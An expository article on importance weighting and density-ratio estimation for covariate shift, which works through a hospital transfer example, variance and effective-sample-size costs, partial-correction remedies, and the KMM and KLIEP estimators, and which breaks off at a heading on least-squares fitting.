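# Density-ratio and covariate-shift corrections for transferring a classifier to a target with little data, and where they fail

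## Learning from a large source sample and a small target sample

Density-ratio correction, also called importance weighting, is a statistical technique for training a classifier on data from one population when the classifier has to work on another. A classifier is a rule that assigns a category to a set of measurements. A diagnostic classifier, for instance, takes a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results and returns "disease" or "no disease". People usually build classifiers by fitting them to examples whose correct category they already know, and those examples often come from a different population than the one where the classifier will be used.

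Suppose Hospital A has 100,000 patient records with confirmed diagnoses. Hospital B wants a classifier for its own patients but has only 60 such records. If one patient in ten has the disease, about six of those 60 records will be from patients who have it. Density-ratio methods train on A's records, giving more weight to those that resemble B's patients and less to the rest. The aim is for the reweighted records to substitute for a large sample from B. The rest of this section examines whether this works better than simpler options, such as ignoring A and learning from the 60 records alone.

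In practice, the source sample can be far larger than the target sample. *Deep Multi-Modal Transfer Learning for Augmented Patient Acuity Assessment* describes a project with 48,400 ordinary intensive-care stays and 51 stays in specially equipped rooms. In *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, Kouw and Loog (2019) use a smaller example of heart patients from one hospital in Budapest and another in Long Beach, California. The Long Beach patients are older, and a straight-line boundary fitted to age and cholesterol in the Budapest data fits them poorly.

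### Risk, source and target

Write x for a patient's measurements (the input), y for the diagnosis (the label) and f for the classifier. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over a whole population:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because that would take every patient the hospital might ever see. The usual substitute is the average loss over the n examples at hand,

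(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the procedure called empirical risk minimisation picks, from some family of candidate rules, the one that makes this average smallest. As Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, the procedure rests on one crucial assumption: the rule will go to work on the same population that supplied the examples.

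In the hospital case that assumption fails. Hospital A's patients are the source population, with joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs and labels. Hospital B's patients are the target population, with joint distribution q(x, y). B needs to know the target risk, the expected loss under q, and can estimate it imperfectly from either hospital's records. Suppose a classifier errs on 20% of B's patients. An estimate of its error rate from 60 fresh records at B has a standard error of about five percentage points. An estimate from A's 100,000 records has a standard error of only about a tenth of a point, but it is an estimate of the error rate on A's patients. Collecting another million records at A would reduce the standard error further but still would not measure the error rate at B.

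### Two kinds of scarcity

Hospital B can be short of data in two ways. It may have 60 confirmed diagnoses plus 50,000 records that no clinician has reviewed. Only labels are scarce in that case, because B can use the unreviewed records to describe its patients in detail. Alternatively, B may have opened last month and have only the 60 records. Inputs are then scarce too, and B must use the same 60 records to describe the target population, train the classifier and test it.

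Researchers have studied both situations, but results from one do not automatically carry over to the other. Kouw and Loog work with unlabelled target data, on the grounds that they are usually easier to get than labels. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) contrasts that line of work, which assumes abundant unlabelled target inputs, with importance-weighting methods that estimate their weights from a small labelled target set. A method that performs well with 50,000 unlabelled records from B may have too little data when there are only 60.

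### Four kinds of shift

How A's records can help depends on how the two populations differ. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting a joint distribution into factors:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of measurements among the patients who come in, and p(y | x) is the probability of disease for a patient with given measurements. In the second split, p(y) is how common the disease is, and p(x | y) is the distribution of measurements among patients who have the disease or among those who don't. The target has the same factors, with q in place of p, and each kind of shift is defined by which factors change.

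- Covariate shift: p(x) and q(x) differ, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. B's patients are older than A's, but a 70-year-old with a given set of results is equally likely to be ill at either hospital.
- Label shift: p(y) and q(y) differ, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The disease is six times as common at B, a referral centre, but sick patients look alike in both places, and so do healthy ones.
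- Conditional shift: p(y | x) and q(y | x) differ. B's doctors apply a stricter definition of the disease, so identical measurements lead to a diagnosis less often.
- Joint shift: p(x, y) and q(x, y) differ, with no assumption about which part changed. B has older patients, more disease and its own coding habits, and nobody has worked out which of these matters.

The term "covariate shift" goes back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey illustrates it with a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes people's habits but not the risk for a person with any particular habits. The inputs cause the label in this example, but in diagnosis the disease usually causes the symptoms. Kouw and Loog report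 that causality researchers associate this second direction with label shift, so label shift is often the more natural first guess for a hospital.

Label shift can change the probability of the label given the input, which covariate shift assumes is fixed. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, and a certain test result is ten times as common among the sick as among the healthy at both. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that result has a 34% chance of disease at A and an 81% chance at B. A correction designed for one kind of shift can therefore make predictions worse under the other.

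The kind of shift can also depend on details of record-keeping. Dockès and colleagues simulate the prediction of tumour volume from scans. If the hospital discards noisy scans, the mix of images changes but the relation between image and tumour stays the same, which is covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to be included in the dataset, the relation itself changes, because the dose affects the image and the classifier has no record of it. In both cases, the inputs alone would show a changed mix of images. Kouw and Loog concede that the assumptions of equal conditional distributions cannot be verified in practice. Without labels from B, one cannot tell covariate shift from conditional shift, and 60 labels allow only a rough check.

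### Support

The support of a distribution is the set of examples it can produce, or formally the set of (x, y) pairs with density above zero. The source covers the target if every kind of example that can occur at B can also occur at A, even if only rarely. If A admits few patients over 80, a reweighting method can make each of them count for more, but if A never admits any, there are no records to reweight.

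Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. No set of weights will make its sex distribution resemble that of the general population. In principle, the source can safely include kinds of patients that never appear in the target, because their records receive a weight of zero.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four cases, in which the source and target supports match, the source's is wider, the target's is wider, or the two only partly overlap. Ordinary importance weighting is sound in the first two. To show what happens in the others, they built a toy problem on a grid of four squares, with source data in only the left two squares, target data in all four, and one labelled target example per square. In one version, the reweighted classifier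 happened to draw a good boundary across the squares where it had no training data. In another, it failed completely. Training on the four target examples alone was also unsatisfactory because there were so few.

Checking coverage is hard when the target sample is small. A subgroup that makes up 1% of B's patients has a 55% chance of being absent from a random sample of 60, so B may not find out that it has patients whom A never treats. Fang and colleagues add that existing two-sample tests are little help, since they can detect that the distributions differ but not whether their supports do.

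### The two-step scheme

Most density-ratio methods work in two steps. The first estimates a weight for each source example, the density ratio w = q/p, which says how much likelier that example is at B than at A. Under covariate shift the ratio involves only the inputs, q(x)/p(x), so unlabelled records from B are enough to estimate it. Under joint shift it involves inputs and labels together, and B must supply labels. The second step trains the classifier on A's records with each loss multiplied by its weight, so that it minimises

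(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the weights are exact and the source covers the target, this weighted average has the target risk as its expected value.

Estimating the weights and training with them are both risky with little data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes plain weighted training as well behaved in large samples but numerically unstable in small ones. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the density ratio is either bounded or known exactly. Hospital B has no guarantee that either assumption holds.

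*A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) also objects to having two steps at all, citing Vladimir Vapnik's principle that, when information is limited, one should avoid solving a more general problem on the way to the one of interest. B wants a boundary between sick and healthy patients. Estimating how two whole patient populations differ may well be harder, and errors in that estimate carry over into the classifier.

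### The rivals

A reweighted classifier has three obvious alternatives. Source-only training fits the classifier to A's records without weights and uses it unchanged at B. Target-only training uses only B's 60 labelled records. Some papers, including Fang and colleagues', call this "Val-only" because they treat the small target sample as a validation set. Fine-tuning trains on A's records, then continues on B's.

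A model trained only on source data can perform worse than chance on the target. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* reports a model with an AUROC of about 0.40 on a new cohort. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random ranking scores 0.5. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a mortality model from Boston on Amsterdam data and got 0.489. Training from scratch in Amsterdam gave 0.963, and fine-tuning gave 0.974. However, Amsterdam had thousands of stays to train on, so its strong local result is little evidence of how well local training would work at a hospital with 60.

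*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) is more useful here because it varied the amount of target data. In a transfer from a Boston database to a Swiss one, a source-only neural network reached an AUROC of 0.676. The same kind of network trained on 5% of the Swiss data reached only 0.567. It matched the source-only network with 10% of the data and reached 0.748 with all of it. That 5% is about 1,200 stays, some 75 of them with sepsis, so even the weaker target-only model had twenty times Hospital B's sample. The amount of target data needed to match the source-only network also varied between targets. When the target was a large database from many American hospitals, a network trained on 5% of it (about 5,000 stays) did slightly better than the source-only network.

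In the same study, fine-tuning only the network's last layers performed poorly, but fine-tuning every layer was the best strategy on average for target samples of up to 8,000 stays. Pooling the two datasets came second. Neither Tranchellini and colleagues nor Pardo and colleagues tried importance weighting, so their results show only how well the alternatives can perform.

### Why the target-only comparison matters

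Most papers that propose a transfer method show that it beats source-only training. This shows that the correction repaired some of the damage done by the shift, but not whether A's records were worth using. If source-only training gives a 30% misdiagnosis rate on B's patients, reweighting 25% and target-only training 20%, the correction works, but B should still train without A's data.

Leaving out the target-only baseline can make transfer look much more useful than it is. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* reports all three scores for one hospital. A model trained on an American database scored 0.86, the same model scored 0.93 after further tuning on the hospital's own data, and a model trained on the hospital's data alone scored 0.92. Adding the source data therefore raised the score by only 0.01. For a second type of model the three scores were the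 same, but accuracy was lower with the source data (0.78) than without them (0.84).

A loss of this sort is called negative transfer. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) define it as an algorithm's target risk when trained with the source data minus its target risk when trained without them. A positive difference means that the source data did harm. Using the same algorithm both times isolates the effect of the source data, which is useful for theory, but Hospital B has a more practical question and should set a harder test. With 60 records, it would be unlikely to train a deep network from scratch. It would instead fit a simple model with a few well-chosen inputs, and a reweighted classifier should have to beat that model.

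More target labels raise the target-only baseline, and Wang and colleagues point out that with plenty of target labels, even a slightly different source can hurt. But the same labels also make it easier to find out which parts of the source data still apply.

Studies that assume no target labels omit the comparison with a target-only classifier because they have no labels to train one. Wang and colleagues note that the baseline is then close to random guessing, so negative transfer rarely appears. Kouw and Loog exclude target labels from the scope of their review. The omission is reasonable in that setting, but much of the covariate-shift literature belongs to it. A hospital with 60 target labels therefore cannot conclude from that literature's successes that reweighting will outperform a classifier trained on those labels.

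## How reweighting corrects the source sample, and what it costs in variance

Multiplying each loss by its density ratio turns an average over Hospital A's patients into an estimate of the average loss over Hospital B's. We assume for now that B knows the true ratio for each of A's records. This amounts to giving B unlimited target inputs, so only its labels are scarce, and weighted training under covariate shift does not use them. A real hospital has to estimate the ratios, and its errors would add to the problems that arise even with perfect weights.

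### From source average to target risk

Write the target risk of a classifier f as a sum over all possible patients, or as an integral if the measurements are continuous. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, y) gives

E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

= E_p[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)].

The second line needs the source to cover the target, because it divides by p(x, y). Covariate shift enters only when B works out the weight:

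w(x, y) = q(x) q(y | x) / [p(x) p(y | x)] = q(x) / p(x).

The conditional probabilities cancel because they are equal. Rosenberg (2021), in *Covariate Shift*, goes through the same steps in a set of lecture slides.

Violating each of the two assumptions causes a different error. If 5% of B's patients are of a kind that A never admits, the true weights average 0.95 over A's records instead of 1, and the weighted average counts those patients' losses as zero. If the hospitals define the disease differently, even a weighted average with perfect weights estimates the risk on B's patients as A's doctors would have diagnosed them, not as B's doctors would.

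Suppose patients over 70 make up 10% of A's records and 40% of B's patients, and the hospitals do not differ within each age group. An older patient's record gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a younger patient's gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. A classifier that errs on 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones has an error rate of 12% at A and 18% at B. The weighted error rate over A's records is 0.1 × 4 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.67 × 0.1, or 18%, which matches the rate at B.

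Statisticians had long used weights of this kind in sample surveys. Shimodaira brought them to prediction in 2000 with *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, and *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) credits that paper with starting the field. Shimodaira proved that when the model is misspecified, the density ratio is the best weight as the sample grows without limit. The conclusion is different for a correctly specified model. The proof does not establish which weight is best for a sample of a given size, which is the subject of most later work.

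The identity also holds only for a classifier fixed in advance. Training compares many classifiers and keeps the one with the lowest weighted average, so it can select a poor classifier whose average is low by chance. This is more likely when the weighted averages fluctuate more.

### Effective sample size

With n independent source records, the weighted average has variance

(1/n) { E_p[w² ℓ²] − R_q(f)² },

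where R_q(f) is the target risk. The weights enter squared, so a record with weight 4 counts sixteen times as much in the first term as a record with weight 1 and the same loss.

To express this cost as a number of examples, Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, treats the weights as fixed numbers and the losses as independent with a common variance σ². The weighted mean Σwℓ / Σw then has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)². A plain average of m losses has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

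n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The true weights average 1 over the source, so in a large sample Σw is close to n and Σw² is close to n E_p[w²]. Hence

n_eff ≈ n / E_p[w²].

In the age example, E_p[w²] = 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 2, so A's 100,000 records have an effective sample size of about 50,000. That loss is easily acceptable for a hospital with only 60 labels of its own.

The increase in variance can be far larger. Owen describes a simulation meant to estimate how often a software project would run past 70 days. The simulation stretched every task to four times its usual length and then reweighted the results. The 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one project carried 43% of the total weight.

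The formula is only a rule of thumb. Owen points out that the weights are not fixed, since the same patient supplies both the weight and the loss. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by treating the squared deviation of the loss as unrelated to the weight. In the age example they are related, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes on the patients with large weights. Computing the variance of the weighted mean directly for that classifier gives an effective size of about 37,000, not 50,000. A classifier whose mistakes were among the younger patients would have a larger effective size than the formula gives.

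Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, retrace the derivation of the effective sample size and conclude that its assumptions make the result hard to accept even as a reasonable approximation. One of their objections is that the figure computed from a sample always lies between 1 and n, whereas the true value falls to zero when the variance is infinite. A hospital that sees an effective size of 40 therefore cannot tell whether the variance is large or infinite.

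### A bound on the error

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this cost into a guarantee for learning. They too assume known weights. For losses between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than M, a fixed classifier h satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_p[w²] log(1/δ) / n),

where R̂_w(h) is its weighted average loss on the source sample. When training chooses from a finite set of classifiers, the logarithm of their number joins log(1/δ) in both terms.

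The largest weight appears only in the term that shrinks like 1/n. The last term usually dominates, and it is the same size as it would be with n / E_p[w²] unweighted examples. In the age example, with 100,000 records and δ = 0.05, the last term is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 without any shift.

A better proof could not remove the dependence on E_p[w²], because Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It applies when the family includes a classifier that is always wrong and the weights vary enough relative to their maximum. Under these conditions, there is some fixed positive probability that at least one classifier in the family has a weighted average that differs from its target risk by at least √((E_p[w²] − 1) / (4n)).

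Many natural pairs of distributions have no largest weight. For these, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that needs only a finite E_p[w²]:

R_q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) √E_p[w²] · [(d log(2en/d) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8).

The bound holds for all classifiers in the family at once. The quantity d measures how flexible the family is, and for linear boundaries it equals the number of inputs plus one. The error shrinks more slowly, with exponent 3/8 instead of 1/2.

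The bound shows how the error depends on the shift, but it is too loose to plan with. With 10,000 source examples, ten inputs, δ = 0.05 and a second moment of 12, the term added to the weighted average is about 1.5, which is more than the maximum risk of 1.

### The Gaussian case

Two bell-shaped populations show how fast the second moment grows. Let the source inputs have mean zero and the target inputs mean m, with every input independent and of variance 1 in both. The weight is

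w(x) = q(x) / p(x) = exp(m·x − |m|²/2),

where |m|² is the sum of the squared moves in the separate inputs. Squaring it and averaging over the source gives

E_p[w²] = exp(−|m|²) E_p[exp(2m·x)] = exp(−|m|²) exp(2|m|²) = exp(|m|²).

The cost is exponential in the total squared move, so small shifts in many inputs add up.

| Move of the target mean | Squared move | E_p[w²] | Worth of 10,000 source examples |
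|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in one input | 0.25 | 1.3 | 7,788 |
| 1 in one input | 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 0.5 in each of ten inputs | 2.5 | 12 | 821 |
| 1 in each of five inputs | 5 | 148 | 67 |
| 1 in each of ten inputs | 10 | 22,026 | 0.45 |

With ten inputs that each shift by about 0.7 standard deviations, 10,000 source examples are worth roughly 60, as many as Hospital B already has. With 100,000 source examples, the break-even shift is about 0.86 standard deviations per input. These break-even points are crude because they compare sample sizes, not classifiers, but they show that a large source sample helps less than its size suggests. Ten times as many records allow each input to shift by only about 0.14 standard deviations more.

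Differences in spread can do even more damage. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give the general formula for Gaussians. For one input with source variance s², target variance t² and a move of m in the mean, it reduces to

E_p[w²] = s² / √((2s² − t²) t²) · exp(m² / (2s² − t²)) when t² < 2s²,

and the second moment is infinite otherwise. The reason lies in the tails. Far from the centre, w²p behaves like exp(−x²/t² + x²/(2s²)), and this dies away only if t² is smaller than 2s². With several independent inputs, a single one that breaks the condition makes the whole second moment infinite.

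If the target variance is twice the source variance, the target's standard deviation is only 41% larger. If blood pressure varies that much more among B's patients than among A's, the weighted average has no useful variance formula, even though A's patients cover every value. When the target is narrower than the source, the weights always have a finite second moment, so a source that is too broad is much safer than one that is too narrow.

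Cortes and colleagues trained a linear classifier with the true weights on two-dimensional data whose source and target clusters were placed differently, averaging over 40 runs. They tested both sides of the threshold where the variance of the weights becomes infinite. When the source standard deviation was 0.75 of the target's (a variance ratio of 1.8), the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. At 0.3, it was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. They also explain why extra data can fail to help. If the target's standard deviation is ten times the source's, the most extreme of n source points gets a weight of order n^0.99, so a few outliers dominate at almost any sample size.

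Reweighting can still work when the second moment is infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that variance often overstates the number of examples needed. They show that this number is roughly exp(KL), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log w over the target. By Jensen's inequality, exp(KL) is never larger than E_p[w²], and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large.

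For Gaussians with equal means and a target variance exactly twice the source's, E_p[w²] is infinite, but exp(KL) is only 1.2. The weighted average can therefore still stabilize when the target variance is slightly more than twice the source's. When the target's standard deviation is ten times the source's, however, exp(KL) is about 10²⁰, far more than the number of patients at any hospital.

For a shift of 1 in each of ten inputs, exp(KL) is 148, while the second moment is 22,026. The smaller figure is also rough, because log w has a standard deviation of 3.2, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the weight by 24. The estimate that 10,000 source records are worth less than one example is therefore too low. An effective size computed from such a sample would usually be in the tens, because the sample contains none of the rare, enormous weights that make the true second moment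 so large, but that is still no better than B's 60 labels.

The missing weights can also make a bad estimate look precise. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the source is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The estimated standard deviation of the weighted average stayed fairly small at sample sizes from one to a million, which understated the actual error. They suggest measuring the heaviest example's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only when this share is small, say below 1%. This check detected the problem in the coin example, but they also construct a case where it fails.

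### Partial correction

If a few large weights cause the trouble, B can shrink them and accept some bias in return. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) justifies several such remedies by the fact that the second moment of the weights controls the variance of the weighted loss. Three of them change the weights directly:

- Flattened weights raise each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives source-only training and a power of 1 gives the full correction.
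- Clipped weights replace every weight above a cap c by c.
- Relative weights replace q/p by q / (αq + (1 − α)p), for some α between 0 and 1. They can never exceed 1/α.

The age example shows how each one affects the estimate. All error rates are for the same classifier, whose true error at B is 18%, and each average is divided by its total weight.

| Weights | Over 70 | 70 or under | Share of weight on over-70s | Estimated error at B | Effective size of 100,000 records |
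|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | 12.0% | 100,000 |
| Relative, α = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 18% | 13.6% | 93,000 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.82 | 21% | 14.3% | 87,000 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 25% | 15.0% | 80,000 |
| Full | 4 | 0.67 | 40% | 18.0% | 50,000 |

All three remedies would be a mistake here. The fully weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and clipping reduces that error but introduces a bias of 3 points. More records from A would shrink the standard error but not the bias. Partial correction makes sense only when the full weights leave so few effective examples that noise is a larger source of error than the bias from correcting partially.

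#### Flattening

Shimodaira proposed flattened weights in the same 2000 paper. They introduce bias because training then targets a population between the source and the target, with density proportional to p^(1−λ) q^λ. In the Gaussian case with unit variances, this population's mean is shifted by λm instead of m, and the effective sample size becomes n exp(−λ²|m|²). If the mean shifts by 1 in each of ten inputs, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the effective size of 10,000 source examples from 0.45 to 821. The resulting classifier suits patients halfway between the two hospitals, and whether it also suits hospital B's patients depends on how badly the model is misspecified.

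One way to choose λ is to fix the effective sample size in advance. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) does this when evaluating methods for estimating quasar distances. It sets the effective size at 30% of the test set, which gives an exponent of about 0.36, and also reports results for the full weights. This rule controls the variance but ignores the bias. Shimodaira proposed an information criterion that accounts for both, and importance-weighted cross-validation is a later alternative.

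#### Clipping

Clipping leaves most weights unchanged but undercounts patients who are common at B and rare at A. If the classifier errs more or less often on these patients than on others, the estimate is biased. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), which uses weights for a different purpose, picks the largest cap that keeps the effective sample size above a chosen level. B could set its cap the same way.

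On their problem with a standard-deviation ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues saw no change from clipping until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made the results worse. They suggest that clipping helps less when large weights are genuine than when they come from estimation errors. In the same experiment they tried a gentler method, which sorts the source examples by weight, divides them into groups and gives each example its group's average weight. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation. With the averaged weights, the classifier improved faster with sample size than it did with the ordinary weights. Giving every example in a group the same weight introduces bias, but the bias is small when the original weights within each group are similar.

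#### Relative weights

Yamada and colleagues introduced relative density ratios in 2011 (cited in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2023). Owen uses the same formula in simulation, under the name "defensive mixtures". In that setting, the analyst draws a share α of the sample from the target, so the denominator αq + (1 − α)p is the true sampling density and the weights cause no bias. B has only A's records, which all come from p, so dividing by the mixture gives too little weight to the patients A rarely sees, and the bias grows with α.

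### Pulling the weighted fit toward the unweighted one

Reddi, Póczos and Smola (2015), in *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction*, keep the full weights and restrict the classifier instead. They start from the observation that the best source classifier and the best target classifier are often closer together than the two populations are. Their method has three steps:

1. Train on the source without weights, to get coefficients θ_source.
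2. Estimate the density ratio.
3. Train again with weights, minimising Σ wᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_source‖².

The third step penalises the coefficients' distance from the unweighted solution, rather than from zero as in ordinary regularised training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the effective sample size is small, the weighted data have little influence, so the coefficients stay close to those from source-only training. For decision trees, the third step fits a second, weighted tree to the errors of the first. Fine-tuning also adjusts a trained model in a second stage, but it uses B's labelled examples, whereas this method reuses A's.

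The penalty biases the classifier toward the source solution. Reddi and colleagues assume covariate shift, bounded weights and a best target solution much nearer to the source solution than to zero. If the last assumption fails, the penalty pulls the classifier in the wrong direction.

The method was tested on 20 public datasets, with linear support vector machines on twelve classification tasks and regression trees on the other eight. Sampling the training data unevenly along its main direction of variation created the shift and reduced the effective sample size to below a third of the training set. The method used estimated weights and no target labels.

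Plain weighting did worse than no weighting on seven of the 20 datasets and lowered the error by only about 1% on average across all of them. The corrected method lowered it by about 5% and beat plain weighting on 17 datasets. Reddi and colleagues write that they never found the corrected method worse than the unweighted solution, but in their results its mean error was 3% higher on two datasets, fourclass and cadata. Both differences are within the spread of the repeated trials, so the method looks fairly safe but not risk-free. On simulated data, it helped most at small effective sample sizes and was marginally worse than plain weighting at large ones.

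### Averaging over exponents

The best exponent for flattening depends on things B does not know, such as the noise in the labels and how wrong its model is. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) avoids choosing one by fitting a linear regression at each exponent from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and taking a weighted average of the eleven fits. The paper covers numerical prediction, not classification.

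The method picks the averaging weights that minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the squared difference between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted fit, measured on target inputs. Minimising this term alone would always select the fully weighted fit, which has the least bias and usually the most noise. The second term is a penalty that grows as the average shares more of that fit's noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a misspecified model and bounded density ratios, the error approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates as the sample grows.

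In their main simulation, the true relation had cubic terms and an interaction that the linear model left out. The data had six inputs, with 50 to 200 labelled source examples, 1,000 target inputs and no target labels. By the Gaussian formula, the second moment of the true weights is about 7 under their milder shift and 11 under the stronger one. Fifty source examples therefore give an effective sample size of about seven under the milder shift and five under the stronger one, for a model with seven coefficients to fit.

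Unweighted regression did well when the source sample was small and the labels were noisy. Stronger correction became more competitive as the noise fell, because the bias of the unweighted fit then mattered more. The average stayed competitive throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted birth weight from twenty characteristics of the mother, the pregnancy and the infant, using US birth records from 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they measured how much each method's squared error exceeded the best method's. The table gives the average gap for four of the ten methods, in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

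| Source labels | Averaging | No weights | Full weights | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.3 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Full weighting had the largest gap of all ten methods at every sample size, and clipping the top tenth of the weights barely changed it. Averaging had the smallest gap at every size, though its lead over unweighted regression was modest. The source samples were tiny compared with Hospital A's, and the disadvantage of full weighting had nearly vanished at 200 examples, so these results are weak evidence about a source of 100,000. Zhang and colleagues also did not fit a model to labelled 2024 births alone, so we don't know whether a model fitted to 60 of them would have beaten all ten methods.

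## Estimating the density ratio from samples, and the effect of few target inputs

Hospital B does not know the true weights, so it has to estimate them from two lists of patients: n source inputs x₁, …, xₙ from Hospital A and m target inputs t₁, …, tₘ of its own. Under covariate shift, neither list needs labels, so the relevant shortage here is of target inputs.

### Dividing two estimated densities

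The obvious method is to estimate p from A's records and q from B's, then divide q by p. When p is small, a small error in its estimate can change the weight a lot. Suppose some kind of patient has density 0.02 at B and 0.002 at A, so the true weight is 10. If the estimate for A is 0.001, the weight doubles to 20. Where both densities are 0.1, underestimating A's density by the same 0.001 changes the weight only from 1 to about 1.01.

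*Learning under Target Shift* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons to avoid the method. The other is that density estimates quickly become less accurate as the number of inputs grows. The errors are worst for patients who are rare at A, and these patients often have the largest weights. Most researchers therefore estimate the ratio directly, without estimating either density.

### Kernel mean matching

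Huang and colleagues proposed kernel mean matching in 2007. The method looks for weights that give A's patients the same averages as B's. Matching the average age alone would leave a great deal open, so it matches the averages of a very large set of functions at once. A kernel makes this practical. It is a measure of similarity between two patients, usually K(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2σ²)), where the width σ determines how close two patients must be to count as similar. The weights minimise

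‖ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ Φ(tⱼ) ‖²,

where Φ(x) stands for all those functions evaluated at x. Nobody has to compute Φ, because expanding the square leaves only similarities:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢ wₖ K(xᵢ, xₖ) − (2/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ K(xᵢ, tⱼ) + constant.

The second term favors weight on source patients who resemble B's patients, and the first penalizes concentrating that weight on source patients who resemble each other. Each weight must lie between zero and a fixed cap, and the average weight must be close to 1.

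The method outputs n weights, one for each source record, but no formula for the weight of a new patient. This makes it hard to choose σ by testing the weights on held-out records. A common default is the median distance between records, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, see no strong justification for it. The method is also computationally demanding for a large source, since A's 100,000 records have ten billion pairwise similarities.

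### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, fits a function instead of a list:

ŵ(x) = Σₗ αₗ K(x, cₗ), with every αₗ ≥ 0.

The centres cₗ are target inputs, up to 100 of them. If ŵ is right, multiplying the source density by it gives the target density. KLIEP therefore minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and ŵp, which equals

E_q[log(q/p)] − E_q[log ŵ].

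Only the second term depends on ŵ, so the procedure maximises (1/m) Σⱼ log ŵ(tⱼ), the average log weight of B's patients, subject to the constraint that the weights of A's patients average 1. Without that constraint, making every weight larger would always increase the average log weight.

KLIEP chooses σ by setting aside some target inputs, fitting on the rest and computing the average log weight of those set aside. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues present this as an advantage because target inputs are usually abundant. They tested the method with 1,000 target inputs and 100 source inputs, the reverse of B's situation. With 60 target inputs, five-fold cross-validation would score each fit on 12 patients.

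In that test, the two populations were Gaussian and differed by one standard deviation in a single input variable, while the number of variables rose from 1 to 20. The error from dividing two density estimates increased sharply with the number of variables. KLIEP, kernel mean matching and a logistic-regression classifier tended to have smaller errors, provided the kernel width was suitable. When cross-validation chose the width, KLIEP did significantly better than logistic regression.

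### Least-squares fitting

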